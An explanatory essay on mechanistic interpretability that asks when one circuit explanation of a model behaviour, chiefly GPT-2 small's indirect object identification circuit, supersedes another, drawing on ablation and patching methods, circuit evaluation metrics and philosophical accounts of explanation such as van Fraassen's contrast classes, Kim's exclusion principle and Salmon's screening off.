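# When one mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour supersedes another

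## What is being compared when two circuits are offered for one behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by working out the computations inside them. A typical result covers one narrow behaviour of one network, such as how a certain language model copies a repeated phrase or adds two small numbers. Researchers often publish different explanations of the same behaviour in the same network. Sometimes a newer explanation makes an older one unnecessary, but it may only narrow the older one or describe the same mechanism in different words. Sometimes both are still needed because each covers something the other misses. Telling these cases apart first requires knowing what an explanation consists of and how much the experiments behind it can prove.

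### Components, circuits and algorithms

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Inside the network, each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that every part of the network reads from and adds its output to. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks rework the information at a single position. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one part's contribution and then run the rest of the network.

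A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections among them, that somebody proposes as the source of a behaviour. Components are parts that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as attention heads, MLP blocks or, at a finer grain, single neurons.

A circuit is only part of a mechanistic explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into a "where", the circuit, and a "what", the algorithm the circuit carries out. A mapping links activations (the numbers that components put out) to the values they represent in the algorithm. In the paper's illustration, a network recognises rectangles because some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles.

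Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one sense already have every low-level causal fact about a network, down to the last weight, but understand it no better for that. An explanation therefore has to give the algorithm, a simplified description that matches what happens inside the network. This means two teams can disagree about which heads matter, what those heads compute, or both.

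### The Mary and John sentence

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small assigns a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. The usual metric for the task is the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong one's, which averages 3.56.

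Their "what" is a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Their "where" is a set of 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before, and induction heads detect the same thing in another way. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to John. Name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, which is Mary. The circuit also includes a few heads that make the right answer less likely, and some backup heads that normally do little copying.

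### Three ways to intervene

In ablation, the bluntest of the experiments, the researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative and sees what the model can no longer do. Zero is an obvious but arbitrary replacement, because later components may rely on the output's average value. Wang and colleagues therefore used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name belongs in a given position, but not which name it is. A third option, resample ablation, uses the value from one altered sentence instead of an average. To test a whole circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and sees what the remainder can do. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running in this test, so the 26 heads never did the task alone.

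Activation patching replaces an activation with a specific alternative. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which on the Mary and John sentence goes like this:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence, where the answer is Mary.
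3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one, and see how far the answer moves from Mary towards John.

The components an experiment can detect depend on the pair of sentences used. Changing the giver, as here, exposes components that track who receives the drink, while changing the second "John" to "Alice" exposes components that react to repetition. Neither pair exposes a component that registers only that a name comes next, because a name comes next in both sentences.

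The direction of patching also matters. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to the behaviour, and copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If a later component needs two heads at once, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one doesn't break it. An unchanged output may therefore mean that the relevant information was also present elsewhere, or that the patched head needed another head to have an effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, is too quick to treat an unchanged output as a sign that the information was elsewhere rather than in the patched head.

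An interchange intervention uses the same copying operation to test a prediction from a proposed algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm, say "the name that occurs twice", and a place in the network that supposedly holds it. The variable's value is John in the original sentence and Mary in the altered one. Setting it to Mary while the algorithm works on the original sentence changes the algorithm's answer to John. If copying the corresponding activation from the altered sentence also changes the network's answer to John, that is evidence that the network uses this variable and holds it in that place. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

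But the altered sentence changes both which name is repeated and where that name first occurs. Wang and colleagues tested these changes separately. When they gave the duplicate token and induction heads activations from sentences with a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. So these heads pass on the position and very little about the name. The experiment corrected the account of what information is passed on, but did not change the account of where in the model this happens.

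### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three standards for a circuit, which are still in use. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) is the same average when only the circuit C is left intact.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. A score like that supports the claim that the circuit is enough for the behaviour, on average and under one kind of ablation, but does not show that the circuit is specific to that behaviour. In *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models handle gender, the circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun task than the pronoun task's own circuit. A high score also does not establish that the circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026),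 in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted a single circuit from a mixture of addition problems and an unrelated task (recalling which object is in which box). It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit extracted from addition alone, and scored slightly higher on the box task than the circuit extracted for that task.

A circuit can also score too high. The 189 heads in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) perform better on their own than the intact model does. This is useful for doing the task, but it makes the circuit a poor match as a description of the model, because the ablated parts evidently lower the model's performance.

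A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing the model uses for the behaviour. If a model has two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which suffices, one of them alone is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism. To test completeness, researchers remove the same set of components K from both the circuit and the model and compare their remaining performance, F. The difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside C. The IOI circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. It passed on random subsets and on whole classes of heads, but a search designed to find bad subsets turned up gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the standard of the paper that proposed it. One difficulty is that backup heads take over when the name movers are removed, which is known as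 self-repair. Failing the test proves that a circuit omits something, but a circuit that passes may still have a bad subset that nobody has found.

Minimality tests for the opposite fault, which is including components the circuit does not need. For every component v in C, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v after K has a large effect, measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the model's logit difference. This shows that each head contributes something, but not that the circuit is the smallest that would work or that a different set of heads would fail.

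Few circuits do well on every standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) recast the standards as statistical tests: the circuit should perform as the model does, removing it should destroy the ability, and it should contain no redundant connections. Of the published circuits it examined, the one for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed two of the three strict tests. The standards also conflict, since adding heads to make a circuit more complete makes it less minimal. For example, a 79-head circuit for in-context learning kept only about 60% of the model's margin, and the 189-head version that closed the gap is no longer sparse.

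### What fixes the behaviour

A simpler measure than any of these is circuit error. For n inputs x,

circuit error = 1 − (1/n) Σ 1[C(x) = M(x)],

where the bracketed term is 1 if circuit and model give the same answer and 0 otherwise. In words, it is one minus the share of inputs on which the two agree. The yardstick is the model's answer, right or wrong.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the 2022 IOI circuit and measured its agreement with GPT-2 small separately on prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. The circuit scored 0.956 for faithfulness on logit difference and matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Because the model makes few errors (884 in 100,000 prompts), the circuit still disagrees with it on only about 1.2% of prompts overall. The circuit is apparently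 a good explanation of the model's successes on the task, but not of its choices in general.

"The behaviour" is undefined until someone states the task, the range of inputs and the metric. The inputs can matter as much as the metric. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four standard tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. The circuits transferred both ways in only 43 of 136 pairs. IOI is also sensitive to the inputs. One extra mention of Mary before the final clause makes GPT-2 small rank the wrong name higher 23% of the time, and the S-inhibition heads then attend to the repeated Mary too, which the original analysis does not cover.

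The ablation method is a less obvious part of the specification. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit's median score rose from about 87% to well over 100% when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. They also showed that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method even in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only position information, which is identical for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged.

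The comparison also depends on which connections are kept and which faithfulness threshold is used. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, showed that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, rather than only those the circuit lists, can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a standard model and an adversarially trained one need IOI circuits of equal size at 85% faithfulness, but not at stricter thresholds. If two teams differ on any of these settings, their different results may not reflect a disagreement about the model.

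### How a dispute can end

Suppose two explanations address the same behaviour, with everything above held equal. Call the one under challenge A and its rival B. The dispute can end in seven ways, though this list is the report's own and not an established scheme.

| Outcome for A | What the evidence shows | Is A superseded? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A's predictions about the behaviour fail, with or without B | No, A falls by itself |
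| Redundant | A adds nothing to the explanation once B is in hand | Yes |
| Absorbed | A is true but partial, and follows from B | Yes |
| Same as the rival | A and B describe one mechanism | No, there was only one explanation |
| Restricted | A holds for fewer inputs, models or metrics than its authors claimed | No, A stands within the narrower range |
| Complementary | A and B each explain something that the other leaves out | No |
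| Undecided | The evidence does not separate A from B, perhaps because both pass every accepted test (non-identifiability) | No |

B supersedes A only when A is redundant or absorbed, because only then can researchers drop A on the ground that B accounts for everything A got right. An absorbed explanation remains true and may still serve as a convenient shorthand. A refuted explanation doesn't count as superseded, because it would have failed even if nobody had thought of B.

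Whether one circuit supersedes another can depend on which behaviour they are meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues looked for heads to add to the 2022 circuit and found an extension that raised the share of errors reproduced on fresh prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The extension is no improvement if the behaviour is GPT-2 small's success at picking the right name, but if the behaviour includes the mistakes, the original looks like a candidate for absorption. Its name movers still do the copying, but the added heads alter the signal that guides them. Feeding only that altered signal into the original circuit made it pick the wrong name on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

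## When do two explanations compete at all?

One circuit can explain GPT-2 small's successes on the Mary and John task well and its errors badly, because the successes and the errors are different things to explain. Philosophers of science found the same difficulty in everyday explanations, where two people can give different answers to what sounds like one question and both be right because they have understood it differently.

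### Why this rather than that?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that part of the question usually goes unspoken. With the stress on "apple", "Why did Adam eat the apple?" means why he ate that and not some other fruit in the garden. With the stress on "eat", it may mean why he ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but not to the first. The full question is therefore "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives that speaker and listener normally take for granted. A good answer has to favour P over the rest of X.

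A fact that explains an outcome under one contrast may not explain it under another. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a disease that develops from untreated syphilis. If she is comparing him with her other sons, his untreated syphilis explains the difference. But it doesn't explain why he fell ill and the other members of his country club did not, if they have all had untreated syphilis too.

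Context also determines which kinds of factor are worth mentioning. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which four people explain a road death. The physician cites multiple haemorrhage, the barrister a negligent driver, the carriage-builder a faulty brake and the town planner tall shrubbery at the bend. These answers don't contradict each other, but they can't simply be combined either. The planner takes the faulty brake as given and points out that the accident might not have happened with less shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and makes the same point about the brake.

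Activation patching involves both kinds of choice. The metric sets the contrast. The logit difference compares the logits for "Mary" and "John", so a circuit found with it explains why the model gives one name a higher logit than the other, but not why it predicts a name at all. The altered sentence determines what varies and what stays fixed, much as the planner varies the shrubbery and holds the brake fixed.

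Treating every disagreement as a difference of question would make it too easy to call two explanations compatible. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that unless van Fraassen restricts what can count as relevant, his theory allows almost anything to explain almost anything. If he does restrict it, they argued, he has to admit that theories have an objective merit beyond fitting the phenomena, which he denies. Van Fraassen does require that a factor be scientifically relevant before context can select it, but their objection is that he still needs to explain what that relevance is. A similar problem arises for circuits, because a researcher whose circuit fails to explain one behaviour can nearly always find a narrower question that it does answer. The claim that two explanations answer different questions is convincing only if the researchers fixed their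 questions before they saw the results.

### The same goal and the same simplification

Méloux and colleagues define two explanations of a neural network as incompatible if they share an explanatory goal and a strategy for simplifying the network, but propose different computational abstractions. A computational abstraction is an algorithm together with its mapping onto a circuit. In their own work, the goal is to explain the input-output behaviour of one small trained network. The strategy is either to find a circuit first and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm first and then look for it inside the network. Two explanations with the same goal and strategy can conflict because their algorithms differ, or because they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition allows them to count conflicting explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

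Two explanations may not compete if they describe different levels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that in biology mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single step at one level, but at the level below it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. They conclude that researchers shouldn't expect a network to have one true decomposition, and should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, the statement that a name mover head copies a name does not compete with an account of the weights that do the copying.

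Explanations at different levels can still conflict. The statement about the head has consequences for the weights, so it would be false if the weights turned out not to copy names. And when two accounts differ at the same level, the freedom to choose a level doesn't reconcile them. "The duplicate token heads pass on the repeated name" and "they pass on its position" are both claims about what one group of heads sends forward, and the patching experiments on GPT-2 small strongly supported position.

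Two explanations are compatible if the inputs they cover don't overlap. For example, the original account of the Mary and John task and an account of what the model does when Mary appears twice before the final clause could both be right. They would conflict only if someone presented the original circuit as the explanation of the task in general, and restricting that claim would resolve the conflict.

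Accounts of different parts of the network conflict only if at least one of them is supposed to be complete. The 2022 test of the 26 heads left every MLP block running, so an account of what those blocks contribute would add to the explanation rather than contradict it.

The definition gives an awkward result for a network that runs two copies of a mechanism side by side. An account of one copy and an account of the other place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so they are incompatible by the definition even though both copies exist. The accounts conflict only in that neither can be the whole explanation, and this is the safest sense in which to call any two explanations rivals.

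### Kim's exclusion principle

In the late 1980s, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended a much stricter principle, explanatory exclusion, which holds that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. He was arguing against the view that human actions have a physical explanation and also a separate mental one.

Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose a physiological event is sufficient to make someone climb a ladder. The person would then have climbed it whatever else happened, even without the belief and desire that seemed to be their reason. Since the belief and desire were unnecessary, the principle of parsimony lets us drop the explanation that cites them. Kim supported this with the general view that a correct explanation has to correspond to a real relation in the world, normally causation. On this view, an event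 with only one sufficient cause can have only one complete explanation.

Much depends on the words "complete" and "independent", which Kim declined to define. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) considers several readings of "complete". If a complete explanation lists every contributing factor, there can be only one by definition, and Kim's principle rules out nothing of interest. Kim's examples best fit a reading on which a complete explanation gives a sufficient condition. But some events have two sufficient causes, such as the death of a man shot by two assassins. Kim suggested either that an account naming only one assassin is incomplete, or that such cases are exempt from the principle. On Beakley's reconstruction, Kim was really troubled by the idea that every action might have two sufficient causes. Beakley argues that Kim's examples support a weaker principle than his conclusion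 requires.

Kim's original principle excludes only independent explanations, so it can allow two explanations at different levels. Moore gives the example of people judging whether one shape is a rotated image of another. The psychological explanation is that they rotate a mental image, and the neural explanation describes the brain process that carries out the rotation. The principle allows both because the first depends on the second. Kim later withdrew the corresponding allowance for causes, calling it "an empty verbal ploy". Moore proposes doing the same for explanations, so that a complete physical explanation excludes even those that depend on it.

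In interpretability, this stronger principle would rule out every explanation in terms of circuits or algorithms before anyone proposed it, because the weights already give a complete low-level account of any output. Moore could reply that such explanations are unnecessary only in a metaphysical sense and may still be useful. That seems fair, but then the principle doesn't help us decide which explanation of a network to drop.

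Others reject exclusion altogether. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, presents the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties, although the physical ones necessitate them.
- Every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms.
- Some events have causal explanations in mental terms.
- A complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties excludes any in terms of other properties.

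Weslake examines whether an interventionist can deny the last claim. Interventionism is a theory of causation built on the same idea as ablation and patching. On this theory, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other variables stay fixed. Researchers represent these relations in causal models, where each variable must be adjustable independently of the rest. If physical properties fix the mental ones, nobody can adjust the two independently, so they belong in separate models. X counts as a cause if it makes a difference in at least one accurate model, so the physical model's success does not disqualify the mental one. Weslake concludes that the best version of interventionism does make the exclusion principle false, but in a way that exposes a weakness in interventionism.

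Another reply is that the two explanations are about different things, much like the two questions about Adam. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, find none of the standard versions of this reply entirely successful. One can also accept that mental causes always overdetermine their effects, a strategy that *Causal Overdetermination and Kim's Exclusion Argument* (2014) discusses. Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, traces the dispute to how one counts explanations. Kim's principle is plausible only given a further principle about when two explanations are one. Gibb finds both ways of defending that further principle implausible, and would replace Kim's principle with a far weaker one.

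For two circuits at the same level, the closest parallel is the pair of assassins. If each circuit preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated, each is sufficient, and neither result refutes the other. Constant duplication is not so strange in a trained network, though Kim thought it absurd that every action should have two sufficient causes. The Mary and John circuit, for example, already contains two kinds of head that detect the repeated name. Showing that one circuit is sufficient therefore can't rule out a second, though it can make a second less likely.

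### Competing without contradiction

Harman (1989), in *Competition for Evidential Support*, imagines a detective investigating a man's death. The detective would normally treat "he was strangled" and "he was poisoned" as competing explanations, although both could have happened. "His heart stopped beating" also explains the death, but it competes with neither, since strangling and poison both stop the heart. Harman regarded the rules for deciding when hypotheses compete as an unsolved problem. He warned against using probabilities to solve it, because he thought this would get the order backwards for anyone who sees inference to the best explanation as a distinct form of inference.

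Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, use probabilities to describe how hypotheses compete. On their account, competition comes in degrees and can arise in two ways. It is direct when the truth of one hypothesis makes the other less likely before any evidence is considered. For example, a detective who knows that Smith and Jones are sworn enemies will doubt that they robbed a bank together, even though they could have. Competition is indirect when neither hypothesis makes the other less likely in this way, but the same evidence supports both, and accepting one weakens the support that the evidence gives to the other.

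The indirect kind is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an effect has two possible causes, which are independent and each present with probability 0.1. The effect occurs if at least one of them is present, and never otherwise. In 1,000 typical cases the causes would be distributed like this:

| | Second cause present | Second cause absent |
|---|---|---|
| First cause present | 10 | 90 |
| First cause absent | 90 | 810 |

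The effect occurs in 190 cases, all except the 810 in which both causes are absent. The first cause is present in 100 of the 190, so anyone who observes the effect should raise the probability of the first cause from 0.1 to about 0.53. If the observer then learns that the second cause is present, 100 cases remain, and the first cause is present in 10 of them, so its probability goes back to 0.1.

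Statisticians call this explaining away. The effect was evidence for the first cause only because something must have produced it. Once the observer knows that the second cause is there, the effect would have occurred anyway, and it no longer gives any reason to suspect the first. But the first cause is exactly as probable as it was at the start. A refutation would have brought its probability down to zero, whereas here it has only lost what the effect had lent it. (Explaining away concerns the probability of the causes, and so differs from screening off, which concerns the probability of the effect.)

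Schupbach and Glass measure the competition between hypotheses H and H′, given evidence E, as

Comp(H, H′ / E) = ½ [ log( Pr(H | ¬H′ & E) / Pr(H | H′ & E) ) + log( Pr(H′ | ¬H & E) / Pr(H′ | H & E) ) ].

Pr stands for probability, the vertical bar for "given" and ¬ for "not". Each fraction is how many times more likely one hypothesis is, given the evidence, if the other is false than if it is true. The measure is positive when the hypotheses compete, zero when they are irrelevant to each other and negative when they support each other. It is the sum of a direct part and an indirect part. In the example, the first cause has probability 1 if the second is absent and 0.1 if it is present. The ratio is 10 in both directions, so Comp is log 10. All of this is indirect, because the causes were independent to begin with.

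How much two explanations compete depends heavily on their starting probabilities. If each cause had been present half the time, observing the effect would raise the probability of the first from 0.5 to about 0.67, and learning that the second was present would bring it back to 0.5. Comp would then be only log 2. Where duplicate mechanisms are common, finding one is weak evidence against another.

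Two hypotheses can support each other, given the evidence, if neither can account for it alone. Schupbach and Glass give an example in which two independent hypotheses each have probability 0.1, and the evidence has probability 0.8 if both are true and 0.08 if neither is. The hypotheses compete only if the evidence has a probability above about 0.25 when just one of them is true, whichever one it is. Below that, learning that one is true makes the other more likely. Hypotheses that two attention heads each contribute to a behaviour would support each other in this way if a later component needed signals from both.

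Schupbach and Glass also used simulations to see what goes wrong when a reasoner treats compatible hypotheses as mutually exclusive. They generated ten million random cases for each level of direct competition, on a scale from −1 (each hypothesis entails the other) to 1 (each rules the other out). The reasoner still picked the more probable of the two hypotheses with over 97% accuracy once direct competition exceeded about 0.5. The main error was rejecting a second hypothesis that was probably true as well. At a competition level of 0.3, the reasoner found fewer than 75% of the hypotheses that were more likely true than false, and near −1 only 35%.

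Their real example is the extinction of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. An asteroid struck what is now Mexico, and huge volcanic eruptions occurred in the Deccan region of India. Neither event rules out the other. In 2010 Schulte and colleagues argued against the volcanic hypothesis, essentially by saying that the asteroid already accounts for the evidence. This kind of argument, called explaining away, works only if the asteroid is enough. Several critics replied that the evidence is much more probable given both events than given the asteroid alone. Then in 2015 Renne and colleagues argued that the impact had sped up the eruptions. If so, evidence for the asteroid is to some extent evidence for volcanism, and the two hypotheses may not compete at all.

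One could restore a strict contradiction by asking for the primary cause of the extinction, since only one event can be primary. Schupbach and Glass object that this replaces the hypotheses scientists were discussing with different ones. Changing "this circuit produces the behaviour" to "this is the circuit for the behaviour" makes a similar replacement. The second claim excludes every other circuit, but a test of the first does not support that exclusion. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, raises the related puzzle of how a hypothesis with one cause can compete with a hypothesis that adds another, even though the larger hypothesis appears to entail the smaller. The 26-head circuit and the extended version that reproduces more of GPT-2 small's errors are related in this way, and they compete only if somebody claims that the 26 heads are the whole circuit.

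Explaining away also removes only the support that two hypotheses share. Suppose one team established that circuit A can produce a behaviour, and another team proposed circuit B. If the only argument for B was that something in the network must produce the behaviour, finding A removes that argument, and B is only as plausible as it was before. But if the second team patched B's heads in the intact model and saw the answer change, finding A doesn't explain that result away unless A also predicts it.

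## What makes one explanation irrelevant once another is given?

Explaining away weakens the case for a hypothesis, but it does not help when both explanations are known to be true. An explanation can consist entirely of true statements and still cite facts that had nothing to do with the outcome. Philosophers say such facts lack explanatory relevance. They have proposed several accounts of this relevance, and each implies a test for when researchers can drop all or part of an explanation because another has made it redundant.

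### Pills and hexed salt

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and the conditions at the time. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later collected the best-known counterexamples. In one, a person casts a spell on some table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the derivation works. In another, John Jones takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills regularly becomes pregnant, so this derivation works too. Both derivations start from true premises, but the spell and the pills explain nothing. An argument can contain an unnecessary premise and still be valid, but citing a fact as an explanation implies that it made a difference.

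A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score and still include irrelevant parts, just as Hempel and Oppenheim's derivations can include irrelevant premises. For example, the full set of attention heads in GPT-2 small reproduces the model's choices perfectly, no matter how many of the heads contribute nothing to those choices.

Salmon's remedy was the statistical relevance model of 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets it out, a fact C is relevant to an outcome B within a group A if and only if

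Pr(B | A & C) ≠ Pr(B | A).

Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. They are relevant among women, because the probability differs between those who take them and those who don't.

A full explanation on this model divides the group into classes until no further fact would change the probabilities. For example, some patients with a streptococcal infection receive penicillin, and some have a resistant strain. Penicillin helps only against a strain that isn't resistant, so three of the four combinations have the same chance of a quick recovery and form one class. The explanation of one patient's recovery consists of the overall chance of recovery, the chance in each of the two classes, and the class the patient belongs to. A fact is redundant if it would not split any of the classes. Penicillin is therefore redundant in explaining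 what happens to patients with the resistant strain, but not in explaining recovery among patients in general.

Under this model of explanation, an explanation need not make its outcome likely. Salmon's *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (1978) discusses soldiers who developed leukaemia after watching an atomic test at close range in 1957. Far fewer than one in a hundred of those exposed fell ill, but exposure still explains the illness because it raised their risk well above that of the general population. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same facts explain why one soldier fell ill and why another did not.

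### Screening off

Some facts are statistically relevant to an outcome only until another fact is known, and this case bears most directly on rival explanations. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm but doesn't explain it, because low atmospheric pressure causes both.

Suppose that pressure is low on 20% of days. Storms follow 80% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the others. The barometer falls on 90% of the low-pressure days and, being imperfect, on 10% of the others. Suppose also that its mistakes have nothing to do with the weather. Over 1,000 days, the storms would be distributed like this:

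| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | 144 storms in 180 days (80%) | 16 storms in 20 days (80%) |
| Pressure not low | 8 storms in 80 days (10%) | 72 storms in 720 days (10%) |
| All days | 152 storms in 260 days (58%) | 88 storms in 740 days (12%) |

A storm follows on 240 of the 1,000 days, so its probability is 0.24 for someone who knows nothing else. Learning that the barometer has fallen raises this to 0.58. But the barometer adds nothing for someone who already knows the pressure, because the probability is 0.8 on low-pressure days and 0.1 on other days, whatever the barometer does. The pressure still matters to someone who already knows the barometer has fallen, because the probability is then 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it isn't.

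In general, A screens off B from an outcome O when

Pr(O | A & B) = Pr(O | A), but Pr(O | A & B) ≠ Pr(O | B).

Here A is the pressure, B the barometer and O the storm. Salmon used this asymmetry to separate explanatory facts from mere symptoms.

Neural networks contain many such symptoms. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry the information, but nothing in the pond uses it. A successful probe likewise shows that the information is present, but not whether the model's later steps depend on it.

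Screening off has a serious limitation, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. If falling barometers lowered the pressure, and low pressure then caused storms, the table could look the same. The barometer would then be a cause of the storm, but the pressure would still screen it off.

### Judging one answer against another

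Screening off also appears in van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), which comes from the same book as his account of contrast classes. He judges an answer to a why-question in three ways:

- How probable is the answer, given what the people asking already accept?
- How far does it favour the outcome over the alternatives in the contrast class?
- How does it compare with other possible answers? This includes whether another answer is more probable, whether it favours the outcome more, and whether it makes this one wholly or partly irrelevant.

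An answer can favour an outcome while making it less probable, as long as the alternatives become less probable relative to it. Van Fraassen also sets aside the knowledge that the outcome occurred, since including it would give the outcome a probability of 1 whatever the answer.

His example of one answer making another irrelevant is a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admitted women and men at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Janet applied to study history and was rejected. "Because she is a woman" seems to explain the rejection until someone points out that she applied to history. Her choice of department screens off her sex from the rejection.

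Van Fraassen warns against applying this too mechanically. A fact that screens off an answer matters only if it also answers the question that was asked. An answer that is screened off can also be partial rather than irrelevant. "Peter received a heavy blow on the head" explains his death, even though a statement of the exact force would screen it off. In the terms used for circuits, the fuller statement absorbs the vaguer one, which is still true and follows from it. Van Fraassen concludes only that if one answer screens off another, but not the other way around, the first is better in some respect.

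Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, restate the three criteria formally and object that they either are vague or lead to strange predictions. The requirement that a good answer be probable implies that people should cite the likelier of two causes, but in experiments, people prefer the less likely one when an outcome needs both. They argue that the screening-off criterion would always favour the later of two steps in a causal chain, but in some experiments people prefer the earlier step.

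"Always" is a little strong, because screening off works in both directions in a chain where each step determines the next. Van Fraassen noticed this, and his "in some respect" allows an earlier step to be better in another respect. But the objection reveals a problem with Janet's case. If being a woman influenced where she applied, her sex was an earlier cause of the rejection, and the choice of department was the step in between. The department figures are good evidence that admissions staff did not treat men and women differently, but they don't show that her sex had nothing to do with the outcome.

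Harding and colleagues propose instead that an explanation must cite causes, and that a good one helps the listener with whatever they want to do. Kitcher and Salmon had criticised the lack of a restriction on relevance, which this proposal supplies. Suppose a thatched house burns down in a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. A neighbour deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof is helped more by hearing about the thatch. The drought may not be worth mentioning to him, but it was just as much a cause of the fire. So a circuit isn't redundant as an explanation just because it doesn't help an engineer with a particular task.

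### A cause and its intermediate step

The leukaemia case shows why one step in a chain does not make another redundant. A soldier's distance from the blast affects his radiation dose, which affects his risk of leukaemia. If the distance matters only through the dose, it adds no information about the risk once the dose is known. If the distance also fixed the dose exactly, the dose would add no information once the distance was known. Neither would then screen off the other by the definition given above, because the second condition would fail. Van Fraassen's looser definition requires only the first condition, so by his definition each would screen off the other.

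The two facts still do not compete as explanations, because they are parts of one process. An explanation that includes both shows how the distance led to the disease, which neither fact shows alone.

Once a transformer's weights and prompt are given, every activation is fixed, and so are the logits. No further fact about any head can change the probability of the output. If that were enough to make an explanation redundant, quoting the prompt would make every circuit explanation redundant. So would giving the final state of the residual stream at the last token, because everything earlier affects the logits only through it.

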